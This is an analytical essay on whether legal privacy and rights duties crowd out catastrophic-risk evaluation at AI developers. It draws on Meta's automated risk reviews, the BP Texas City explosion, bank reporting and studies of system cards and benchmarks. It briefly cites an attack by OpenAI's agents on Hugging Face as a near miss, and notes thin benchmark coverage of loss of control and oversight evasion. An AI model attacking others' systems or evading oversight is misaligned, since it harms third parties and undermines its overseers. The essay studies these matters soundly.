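Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion. For their 2011 article, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. According to Waldman, these officers treated the law as a minimum. Several described themselves as stewards of customers' data, and some saw their main job as keeping the public's trust.

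Bamberger and Mulligan extended the research to Germany, Spain, France and the United Kingdom in a 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*. They found the strongest corporate privacy programmes in the United States and Germany, where the law left companies the most discretion. Senior privacy officers there had access to top executives and helped product teams early enough to change a design. Where the rules were more detailed, privacy staff tended to rank lower and spend more time on formalities.

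This is hard to reconcile with Edelman's theory, in which the trouble starts with vague law. Bamberger and Mulligan thought vagueness could help a capable officer. Because nobody knew exactly what the FTC would punish next, the officer could tell executives that last year's checklist might not be enough. New laws also required companies to tell people when their data had leaked, so failures became public and expensive. By contrast, an employee who loses a promotion to discrimination may never be able to prove it, and the employers Edelman studied could rely on courts to accept a policy in place of results.

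The two accounts therefore apply under different conditions. Vague duties will probably encourage judgement if outsiders can discover bad outcomes and the responsible officer has the authority to delay a product. They will probably produce only symbolic compliance if regulators check only that offices and documents exist, or if the officer depends on the goodwill of the managers whose products need approval.

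The researchers may also disagree partly because they interviewed different people. A chief privacy officer can honestly describe a culture of trust while an engineer several levels below sees a form to complete before launch. Waldman's earlier interviews found such a gap, with engineers often deciding privacy questions case by case and prioritizing speed. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose leading privacy officers, who were not typical of their profession.

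### Meta's product reviews

Meta has been under FTC supervision since 2012. Under a further settlement, which cost it a record $5 billion, it must review every new or changed product for privacy before launch and document its decisions. Because this duty covers thousands of changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, Meta has a strong incentive to standardise its reviews.

For years human reviewers did almost all of this work, along with reviews of "integrity", Meta's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported internal plans to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Under these plans, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements.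 Humans still review some projects, including those with new risks, but no longer by default.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. According to the internal documents, however, it was also considering automating decisions in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Because the programme reviews app features, "AI safety" may well refer to how a chatbot treats its users rather than to weapons or loss of control. Decisions about products and data in the EU were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

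Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Krieger saw room for automation, but pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. These conditions are close to those in which Edelman would expect symbolic compliance, because the people answering the questions benefit from quick approval.

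That October, Meta cut more than 100 people from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that Michel Protti, who runs compliance and privacy for Meta's products, told staff the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent, automated process. A spokesman said the changes reflected "the maturity of our programme", according to People Matters. The Week also mentions reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing down products.

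If those reports are right, the old reviews were more than a formality, because a purely symbolic review rarely delays anything. The cuts also bear on premise 4, the assumption that freed capacity would go to catastrophic-risk evaluation. Meta found a way to do its privacy reviews with fewer people and laid off the rest. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta also cut 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, its AI division, that week. Few of the privacy reviewers could have tested a model for weapons risks, and Meta could have spent the saved salaries on such tests without announcing it. But nothing Meta told its staff or the press suggests that it automated the reviews to evaluate catastrophic risks more thoroughly.

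It is still unclear whether the automated reviews miss more risks than human ones did. The most favourable evidence concerns a different task, checking changes to computer code. Meta's programmers, helped by AI, had begun to write code faster than colleagues could review it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes a system that scores each change for risk and approves the safer ones automatically. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. These changes were later reversed a third as often as others and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

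The comparison makes the system look better than it is, because the system selects changes that were already unlikely to fail. A bad code change also tends to break something quickly, so people notice it, whereas a company may not learn for years that a feature exposed people's private lives. Automating low-risk reviews is therefore safest where mistakes are easy to notice, and less safe for privacy.

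Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees complained in November 2026 that Meta's automated moderation misunderstood nuance, especially outside English, and that some human teams had lost up to half their staff. Meta said that in its latest tests the newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both claims could be true, since a system can be better on average but much worse on the cases that need judgement.

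There is also a dispute about who should supervise Meta's compliance. According to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, a lawyer for the company told a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the $5 billion settlement. Going by Edelman's evidence, it matters a great deal whether the supervisor checks how well the reviews work or only that they took place.

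### Cheap paperwork and false reassurance

Symbolic compliance weakens one half of the crowding-out argument. In the earlier example, a privacy duty that required 1,000 hours of work took 30 hours from catastrophic-risk evaluation. Suppose the privacy staff instead copy last year's assessment and update it in 20 hours. Under the same assumptions about hiring and staff time, evaluation loses 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes. Critics who call privacy assessments an empty ritual therefore have less reason to call them a heavy burden.

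Ritual compliance can still take a lot of time. Power's "colonised" organisations spend much of theirs producing evidence that nobody uses, and a company might make hundreds of engineers sit through useless training. That would be the worst case for catastrophic-risk evaluation, because the company would lose the hours and learn nothing. Waldman's engineers described something less time-consuming, a privacy team that completed its checklists and let them get on with their work.

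The copied assessment could still do damage through false reassurance. Suppose a chief executive sees several completed reviews and decides against two more weeks of testing by a team of five. At eight hours a day for ten working days, that decision removes 5 × 10 × 8 = 400 hours of evaluation, far more than the 36 minutes. Those lost hours would not appear in the privacy department's budget.

People read too much into symbols of compliance. Waldman cites a survey in which more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share their information, though the policy may say that it does. Dobbin notes that, in psychological research Edelman reviewed, announcing a diversity seminar was enough to make people overlook discrimination around them.

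In each of these examples, however, the symbol concerns the same risk that people stop worrying about. A diversity seminar, for instance, reassured them about discrimination. For privacy assessments to weaken catastrophic-risk evaluation, the reassurance would have to spread from one subject to another. This happened before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, where low injury rates gave managers false confidence about larger hazards. Injuries and explosions are easy to confuse because both count as "safety" in a refinery. An executive is less likely to treat a well-documented privacy notice as evidence that a model won't help someone make a pathogen.

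The confusion is more likely if a company combines its reviews. If one questionnaire covers privacy, young users and AI safety, and produces a single approval, a manager sees only that the product passed. A company can prevent this by reporting catastrophic-risk results separately, with the names of the people who judged them and any doubts they had. Several frontier developers already keep catastrophic risk in a separate framework, so the confusion is probably more likely for a product built on a model than for the release of the model itself.

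### Can catastrophic-risk evaluation become a checklist?

The conditions for symbolic compliance also exist in catastrophic-risk law. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act leaves the choice of tests open, and both the Code of Practice and California's SB 53 build on frameworks that developers wrote for themselves. Companies invented a structure that legislators then treated as what the law requires, a pattern similar to the one Edelman described.

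It is still unclear whether courts and regulators will accept the structure as proof. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face could be an early test. If OpenAI cites its framework and evaluations as evidence of reasonable care, the court will have to decide how closely to examine them.

Evaluation has an advantage over most compliance work because a test can produce an unwelcome result. A manager can write an anti-harassment policy without learning anything about harassment. A team that asks a model to break into a network learns whether it succeeded, and other testers can repeat the attempt. Catastrophic-risk evaluation is therefore harder to reduce to symbolic compliance, as long as the test is difficult and the testers really try.

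Developers can choose easy tests or keep using tests that are no longer informative. Holden Karnofsky had this kind of testing in mind when he worried about people meeting only the letter of Anthropic's old framework.

Bamberger and Mulligan's findings give only partial grounds for optimism. Some safety officers, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, have the standing of the privacy officers they studied. But catastrophes are rare, so safety officers get much less regular feedback than privacy officers, who learn from complaints, leaks and investigations. A developer with poor catastrophic-risk evaluations may go for years without a disaster and conclude that its evaluations are good. Near misses can correct that impression, but only if the developer investigates them and uses the results to revise its tests.

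Checklists are still worth keeping, because they can stop a tired team from forgetting to test a model with its refusals removed, or from launching before an outside evaluator has reported. They are less useful when a model can do something nobody thought to put on the list. Meta's new process sends projects with new risks to human reviewers, but product teams decide which projects those are, so someone under pressure to launch has to recognise the danger first. A developer that evaluated catastrophic risks in the same way would need people with the time to look for dangers outside the questionnaire and the authority to stop a release if they found one.

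## What other industries show about routine and catastrophic hazards

Refineries, banks and factories have much longer safety records than AI developers. In some of these industries, investigators and economists have checked what happened to one hazard while a company or its regulator concentrated on another.

### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge they relied on measured only the bottom nine feet of the tower. At 1:04 p.m. their screen showed about eight feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet, and a separate alarm had failed to sound.

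The liquid overflowed into a pipe, forced open three relief valves and shot out of a tall stack. The stack opened straight into the air and had no flare, which would have burned the liquid off safely. A vapour cloud formed, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited it. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). All the dead were contractors working in or near office trailers, some of which BP had placed within 121 feet of the drum below the stack.

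Refinery engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including neighbours. Measures such as harnesses and seat belts improve personal safety, but process safety depends on sound pipes, working gauges and operators who know what to do when a reading looks wrong. Progress on one is therefore weak evidence of progress on the other.

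### Good injury figures and worried workers

BP's Texas City refinery had a recordable injury rate, the usual measure of personal safety, that was a third of the industry average. In July 2004, its managers told a senior executive that the rate was the best ever. Three workers died there that year, but BP's formula counted a death the same as any other recordable injury.

The injury rate also affected pay. Cost targets determined half of the refinery's bonus and safety a tenth, and in 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure. The refinery did track process safety, for example by recording the share of corrective tasks that staff had completed. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager noted that it had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts such a decline when an employer rewards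 only one of two tasks. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the refinery was also short of money in those years.

Many people at the refinery were not reassured by the injury figures. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 found an exceptional fear of catastrophe, and workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". In February 2005 the health and safety manager wrote in an email that the site was on the verge of something bigger.

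BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining said that the leadership had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that executives were reassured by a misleading figure, because it links the figure to a decision.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, found that BP had wrongly treated falling injury rates at its five American refineries as a sign of acceptable process safety, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". The panel added that other companies had done the same. It studied BP's safety culture and management rather than the cause of the Texas City explosion, so the evidence on that cause comes mainly from the Chemical Safety Board.

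### Where the money went

The Texas City refinery also lost a lot of funding and staff, though mostly to cost cutting. Yearly capital spending fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, first under Amoco and then under BP after the two companies merged. Maintenance spending fell by 41% during the 1990s. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. In 2002, BP engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. In late 2004, executives asked for another 25% budget cut, although the refinery made more than $1 billion in profit that year. The refinery's manager persuaded them to restore some of the money, but less than half.

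Injury prevention may also have taken some capacity from process safety. In 2004 the refinery expanded a programme in which employees watched one another work and reported unsafe behaviour. They made 48,000 observations that year. If each took ten minutes, the total was 8,000 hours, or about what four people work in a year. The refinery's process safety group had only five people, who oversaw between 1,500 and 2,000 changes to the plant each year. But the observers were mostly ordinary workers, who without the programme might have spent those hours on production rather than process safety. The Baker Panel also thought that head office had overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives, and that this might have weakened process safety.

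Attention to personal safety clearly caused false reassurance at the refinery, but it didn't clearly cause the loss of resources. Executives had been cutting budgets for years before the 2004 injury figures appeared. Those figures then made it easier for them to leave the refinery short of money.

Texas City is also an imperfect example of a legal duty crowding out other safety work. American employers must record injuries, but no law made BP base bonuses on them. Federal rules had also required companies to manage process safety since 1992.

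### What the inspectors checked

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, made a mistake similar to BP's. It concentrated its planned inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that this had reduced OSHA's attention to rare disasters. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes one OSHA programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, but Texas City would have been near the bottom of any list ranked by injury rate.

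OSHA had known about the problem for 15 years. After an explosion killed 23 people at another Texas plant in 1989, it promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing where to inspect. Its process safety rules called for long, comprehensive inspections by specialists. Yet from 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors carried out only nine such planned inspections across the roughly 2,800 facilities in the targeted industries, and none at an oil refinery. In Britain, a team of specialists spent 80 to 150 days a year inspecting each of the country's nine refineries.

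OSHA could not have solved this just by sending its ordinary inspectors to refineries. An official in its Houston South office said the country's only fully trained and experienced process safety team worked there and had three or four inspectors. Fewer visits to workplaces with high injury rates would have helped only if OSHA had used the savings to train more specialists.

Penalties gave BP little reason to worry. In the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA collected $77,860 in fines from the refinery. Afterwards it found 301 serious and deliberate violations, evidently because inspectors were now looking for them, and fined BP $21 million.

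### When banks report too much

Banks must tell the authorities about customers they suspect of laundering money. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) explains how heavy fines can make these reports less useful. Authorities may fine a bank for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be criminal, but not for reporting an innocent one. If the fines are high enough, the safest course for the bank is to report almost everything.

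Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are criminal, and its staff judge each transfer correctly nine times out of ten. If they report only the transfers they find suspicious, they will report 90 criminal ones and 990 innocent ones, so one report in 12 will concern a criminal transfer. If they report all 10,000, only one report in 100 will, and the police will learn nothing from a transfer being reported.

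American figures fit the theory. In the decade before Takáts's paper, fines and reports rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. But this only compares trends, and prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons. Takáts proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they would have a reason to leave out the weakest ones.

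Later evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with changes at banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks then filed more reports, both high-quality and weaker ones. The effect came mainly from inspections that led to some action, from a letter of reprimand to a fine. The paper also describes earlier research on the replacement of fixed reporting rules with risk-based ones in the Netherlands and the United States. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on educating banks, but only more numerous in the United States, which relied on harsh penalties.

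The Italian result is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts trouble only when penalties are excessive. Together the studies suggest that enforcement can improve the search for serious cases but can hide them if it penalizes only failures to report.

Banks' excess reports mainly use up their readers' attention. The same could happen to an AI developer's release committee if it received 200 minor privacy findings and one serious finding about cyberattacks in the same format. Catastrophic-risk law could also use up readers' attention by encouraging excess reports. California's SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to report a critical safety incident but not for reporting too many, though its fines are probably too small to cause much over-reporting.

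### Pollution that moves elsewhere

The clearest statistical evidence that a rule about one harm can increase another comes from air pollution regulation. Under the US Clean Air Act, a county breaks the standard if any of its air monitors records too much pollution, and the state must then make factories there cut their emissions. In practice, regulators mostly act against factories within about a kilometre of that monitor.

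Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, used this pattern to compare regulated factories with unregulated ones, accounting for lasting differences between factories and nationwide changes from year to year. Regulated factories increased their emissions into water by 105% and their ratio of water to air emissions by 177%. When regulators acted against an average factory, air emissions at the same company's unregulated factories rose by 11%.

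Air emissions at the regulated factories fell by 38%, according to an earlier version of the paper, Gibson (2016), so total pollution did not necessarily increase. For example, a typical factory that had released 100 tonnes into the air and ten into water would now release 62 and about 20, which is a quarter less in total. Whether people were better off would depend on how harmful each kind of pollution was. The emissions figures come from companies' own reports, which usually give engineering estimates rather than measurements.

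Several earlier studies found no such shift. Gibson argues that two of them missed it because they treated every factory in an offending county as regulated, which diluted the effect with factories that regulators had left alone.

The shift of pollution from air to water has no close equivalent in AI. Some factories clean their smoke by spraying it with water, which leaves dirty water to dispose of, but stopping a chatbot from repeating people's addresses does not create a weapons risk. The rise in pollution at companies' other factories is more relevant because it shows companies doing worse where the rules were weaker. A developer might likewise move engineers from a loosely enforced duty to a strictly enforced one, which could hurt catastrophic-risk evaluation or privacy work, depending on which the authorities enforced less.

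### Inspections that reduced injuries

Studies of inspections are hard to interpret because regulators tend to inspect workplaces that have just had a bad year, and many of those would have improved anyway. California's workplace regulator avoids this problem by choosing some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

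Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' chances of staying in business. This is strong evidence that a firm can improve safety without losses elsewhere. The inspected firms evidently found improvements that cost little or paid for themselves.

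But the study could not have detected a loss of process safety. Suppose each workplace had a one in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year. The expected number of explosions in the inspected group would be 409 × 0.001 = 0.4 a year. If inspections doubled the danger, the expected number would be 0.8, and researchers would need decades of records to detect the difference. Texas City's injury rate was falling too. The result is encouraging about inspections in general, but it is only weak evidence that work on common injuries leaves catastrophic risks unaffected.

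### How far AI developers resemble refineries

AI developers also face many minor harms and very few disasters, and the minor ones are much easier to count. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users produces complaints and wrong answers every day, so staff can tell within weeks whether a change has helped. Catastrophes are too rare for staff to judge changes this way.

Executives at a large AI developer depend on summaries, as BP's did. The Baker Panel found that BP combined its safety figures as they moved up the company, until senior managers no longer saw separate results for each refinery. An AI developer could lose similar detail by combining its test results into one safety score.

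Such a score would probably draw on product safety more than on privacy or human rights. At an AI developer, the closest match for the injury rate is a figure such as how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests. That figure could look excellent even as the model got better at breaking into networks. Because a DPIA produces no such figure, Texas City is a better warning about consumer-safety statistics than about the privacy and rights assessments that critics usually blame.

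The biggest difference is that refinery engineers know how their disasters happen. Before the explosion, the tower had often filled too high during restarts, and the stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents. Engineers therefore knew which warning signs to count, such as overdue inspections and broken gauges, and BP could have improved safety considerably by basing bonuses on them. AI researchers have no comparable list for loss of control. If a developer based bonuses on the number of dangerous-capability tests completed, staff might choose quick, easy tests, repeating BP's mistake within the catastrophic-risk programme.

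AI developers also lack the long records that made the pollution and inspection studies possible. Gibson used more than 20 years of reports from factories across the country, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, and they change their methods every few months. For now, researchers have to learn mostly from near misses, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. BP had near misses too, but it investigated only two of the eight earlier releases from the stack as safety incidents.

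## What AI firms' published documents show

AI developers don't publish how their staff divide their time between privacy assessments and tests for catastrophic risks such as loss of control. They publish annual reports, policies, system cards and benchmark scores, and several groups of researchers have counted the risks that these documents cover. Their results seem to contradict each other. Companies mention discrimination far more often than loss of control in corporate reports, but they write little about privacy or bias in the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI and Anthropic now begin those documents with catastrophic risk.

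### Risks in corporate reports

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company as well as sustainability reports, AI principles and corporate policies. They searched these for 165 terms related to AI and its risks, and had a language model label each matching passage with any of 24 risks it mentioned. A human reviewer then checked the evidence for every company and risk. A company "acknowledged" a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it did nothing about it.

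Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Companies most often acknowledged discrimination (41), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35), fraud and scams (29) and loss of privacy (26). Only four acknowledged that AI systems might acquire dangerous capabilities, and only two acknowledged misalignment, which means AI systems acting against the goals or values of the people they are supposed to serve.

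Thirteen of the 100 companies develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. Most of the 13 are not frontier developers, so these figures are limited evidence that the industry puts rights well ahead of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues classed general-purpose AI as the main AI role of only three: Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. The others include Samsung, Salesforce and China Mobile. The sample excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not listed on a stock exchange.

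The second-place ranking of weapons and cyberattacks is just as easy to misread. The category covers everything from nerve agents to cheaper malware, so it includes a bank that warns its shareholders about hackers using AI. Nine of the 21 financial companies in the top 100 acknowledged this risk, but none of them acknowledged dangerous capabilities or misalignment. The nine were probably thinking of attacks on their own systems.

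Saeri and colleagues also checked whether companies acknowledge the most severe risks. In a companion survey, 272 experts had judged how likely each risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030. The researchers compared the experts' ranking of 23 risks with a ranking by the number of companies that acknowledged each one. The rank correlation was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28), on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. So the companies' attention did not track expert-rated severity, but the interval is too wide to show that they systematically neglect the worst risks. The correlation also covers all 100 companies, most of which are businesses such as banks, manufacturers and drug makers, so it doesn't show how the 13 developers rank risks.

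Companies were more likely to acknowledge risks that experts thought their industry was vulnerable to. The probability rose by 7.4 percentage points with each extra point on a five-point vulnerability scale. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged "competitive dynamics", the risk that developers race each other at the expense of safety, although the experts ranked it among the five most severe. A developer that acknowledged this risk would have to tell shareholders that its own strategy might endanger the public.

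Seventy-one of the top 100 companies described some measure against AI risks, but they seldom linked a measure to a particular risk. These reports therefore can't show how a company that acknowledges both discrimination and misalignment divides its effort between them. Saeri and colleagues also left out model cards (another name for system cards), where a developer would normally report its tests for misalignment.

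### Bias and privacy in release documents

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, concentrated on the documents that developers publish with their models. They examined 186 release reports and 248 later sources, mostly academic papers and leaderboards by outsiders. They also interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers. They looked for evaluations on seven topics:

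- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- uneven performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy, mainly whether a model leaks personal data
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Each document received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. A 0 meant the document contained no evaluation, and a 1 meant it made a vague statement such as "we check for bias". A 2 meant it gave a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and a 3 meant it gave a result with enough detail for a reader to understand it.

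Developers' own documents averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for outside evaluations. The true gap in diligence is probably smaller, because a developer's release report scored 0 for every topic it left out, while an outside paper with nothing to report would seldom have entered the sample. The researchers found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones. Still, 0.77 is very low. Developers' release reports averaged only 0.56, so the 0.77 evidently includes some of the more detailed studies that developers published later.

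Privacy did especially badly, averaging about 0.3 across the 186 release reports, compared with about 0.7 for bias and 0.9 for sensitive content, when the paper's quarterly figures are weighted by the number of models. Data protection law is older and better enforced than any law on chatbots' stereotypes, so if legal pressure decided what developers publish about a model, privacy should have averaged higher than bias. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a lack of reliable methods for testing privacy.

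They also found that reporting had declined, especially on bias and environmental costs. Meta, for example, reported bias in detail for its early language models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely in its latest release. Bias reporting averaged about 0.9 for models released between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2024, fell to about 0.4 over the following year, and rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025.

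That rebound is based on only 11 models. Their average of 1.09 means a total of 12 points, which could come from four thorough reports and seven that omitted the topic. Sensitive content and privacy scores also rose that quarter, so the change may be real, but one or two conscientious developers releasing several models at once could also explain it. Environmental reporting scores did not recover, averaging about 1.7 in 2022 and 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025.

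Interviewees gave some reasons for the decline. One, at a for-profit developer, said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another said companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. A third thought companies concentrate on toxic content because it is more likely than bias to damage their reputation.

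The person who called bias a low priority also said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This supports the part of premise 2 which claims that developers put legally enforced duties first. It gives less support to premise 4. A developer that tests for bias only because the law requires it might well stop if the law changed, but on this account it would still need a commercial or legal reason to spend the saved time on catastrophic risk.

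Someone at a non-profit also complained of a shortage of research staff for social-impact evaluation, and someone at a company said that designing new tests takes an enormous amount of time. Nobody quoted in the paper blamed catastrophic-risk work for either problem.

Reuel and colleagues could not have detected a trade-off between the two kinds of assessment, because they did not score catastrophic-risk tests. For instance, they excluded reports by specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research because these dealt with subjects like biosecurity. To look for a trade-off, they would have had to score biology, cyberattack and loss-of-control tests in the same 186 reports, and check whether a developer's coverage of one kind of risk fell as its coverage of the other grew.

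### System cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The table compares the three leading American developers on the same scale from 0 to 3. Each company's score is the average across its own documents up to 2025.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 1.22 | 2.00 |
| Sensitive content | 1.29 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Uneven performance | 1.18 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
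| Privacy | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.27 |
| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.13 |
| Financial costs | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Labelling and moderation work | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.30 |

Google scored highest on every topic, and Anthropic scored lowest on all but sensitive content. Anthropic's privacy score of 0.11 is equivalent to one vague mention in every nine reports. Of these topics, sensitive content is closest to user safety, but it leaves out much of what a product-safety review would cover, such as whether a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine.

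Catastrophic risk comes first in the recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) opens its card for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, by stating that the model is its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own catastrophic-risk policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The card also includes alignment evaluations, which OpenAI updated later in September.

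Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2, released in November, has a similar order. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card begins with a short account of the model's training. The second section covers the evaluations that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for, including biological threats and a report by METR on the model's capabilities. The third section covers only cyberattacks, the fourth covers safeguards and harmlessness, and the fifth covers the safety of AI agents. None of these five headings mentions privacy or bias, though the fourth section could contain tests of both.

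Catastrophic risk also affects what Anthropic sells. Its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

The order of topics is a crude guide to a developer's priorities. Counting tests is another way to gauge them, but the result depends heavily on what counts as one test. A reasonable rule is to count each named benchmark or exercise once, however many questions it has, and assign it to the harm the testers meant to detect. By that rule, a bias benchmark with tens of thousands of questions and a month-long biology trial with human volunteers each count as one test. Counting questions instead would make the total for bias far larger than for any other harm, while counting pages would probably put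 the biology trial ahead because its designers have more to explain.

Some tests, such as those of whether users can talk a chatbot out of its refusals, concern both user safety and catastrophic risk. Splitting such tests evenly between the two categories would be fairer than classifying them by each developer's own headings.

Length has a further drawback as a measure, because a topic's share of a document falls whenever the rest grows. Only the absolute amount can show a loss. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, puts the card for those models at more than 200 pages. If Anthropic added 20 pages on biology to a 200-page card and changed nothing else, ten pages on bias would fall from 5% of the card to about 4.5%, even though Anthropic had done as much work on bias as before.

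### What public benchmarks test

Developers' release documents include scores on public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues sorted these benchmarks and argued that testing for bias and hallucination crowds out the evaluation of other risks. They found the gap in loss-of-control testing described earlier, and also estimated how well the benchmarks cover each of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice always treats as systemic.

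First, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by the capabilities and tendencies in the Code that each question tested. A language model then labelled the same sample, and its labels agreed with the experts' closely enough that the researchers used it to label all 194,955 questions. The Code does not specify which capabilities lead to which systemic risks, so Prandi and colleagues made those links themselves. For example, they counted questions on offensive hacking towards cyberattacks, and questions on hallucination and bias towards harmful manipulation.

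| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight |

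The 88.2% figure for manipulation is misleading because almost all of it comes from 104,640 questions on hallucination and 56,249 on bias. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The language model counted them because a wrong answer to a factual question is a kind of falsehood, but a wrong answer is not an attempt to manipulate anyone. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 concern misalignment, and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

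The last column shows that these six benchmarks hardly test any of the four risks, including manipulation. A regulator who receives a table of benchmark scores as evidence of safety may therefore learn little about those risks.

The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. Prandi and colleagues first reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which tests they used. OpenAI and Anthropic had both used a bias benchmark called BBQ and biology tests listed under the name SecureBio. The study included BBQ but not SecureBio, although the researchers said they were choosing tests relevant to the Code's list of capabilities. Adding a few hundred biology questions would barely have changed the percentages, but it would have raised the number of questions on weapons from 17 to a few hundred.

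The study has two bigger problems as evidence that legal duties crowd out catastrophic-risk evaluation. The Code's list of capabilities and tendencies has no separate entry for privacy, so Prandi and colleagues did not measure how many questions test it. And the largest group of questions tests whether a model knows the right answer, a check that no privacy or human rights law requires. Customers want correct answers, and exam questions are easy to mark. Researchers published MMLU and BBQ, which together supply nearly 90% of the questions, years before the AI Act became law.

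### Why the documents disagree

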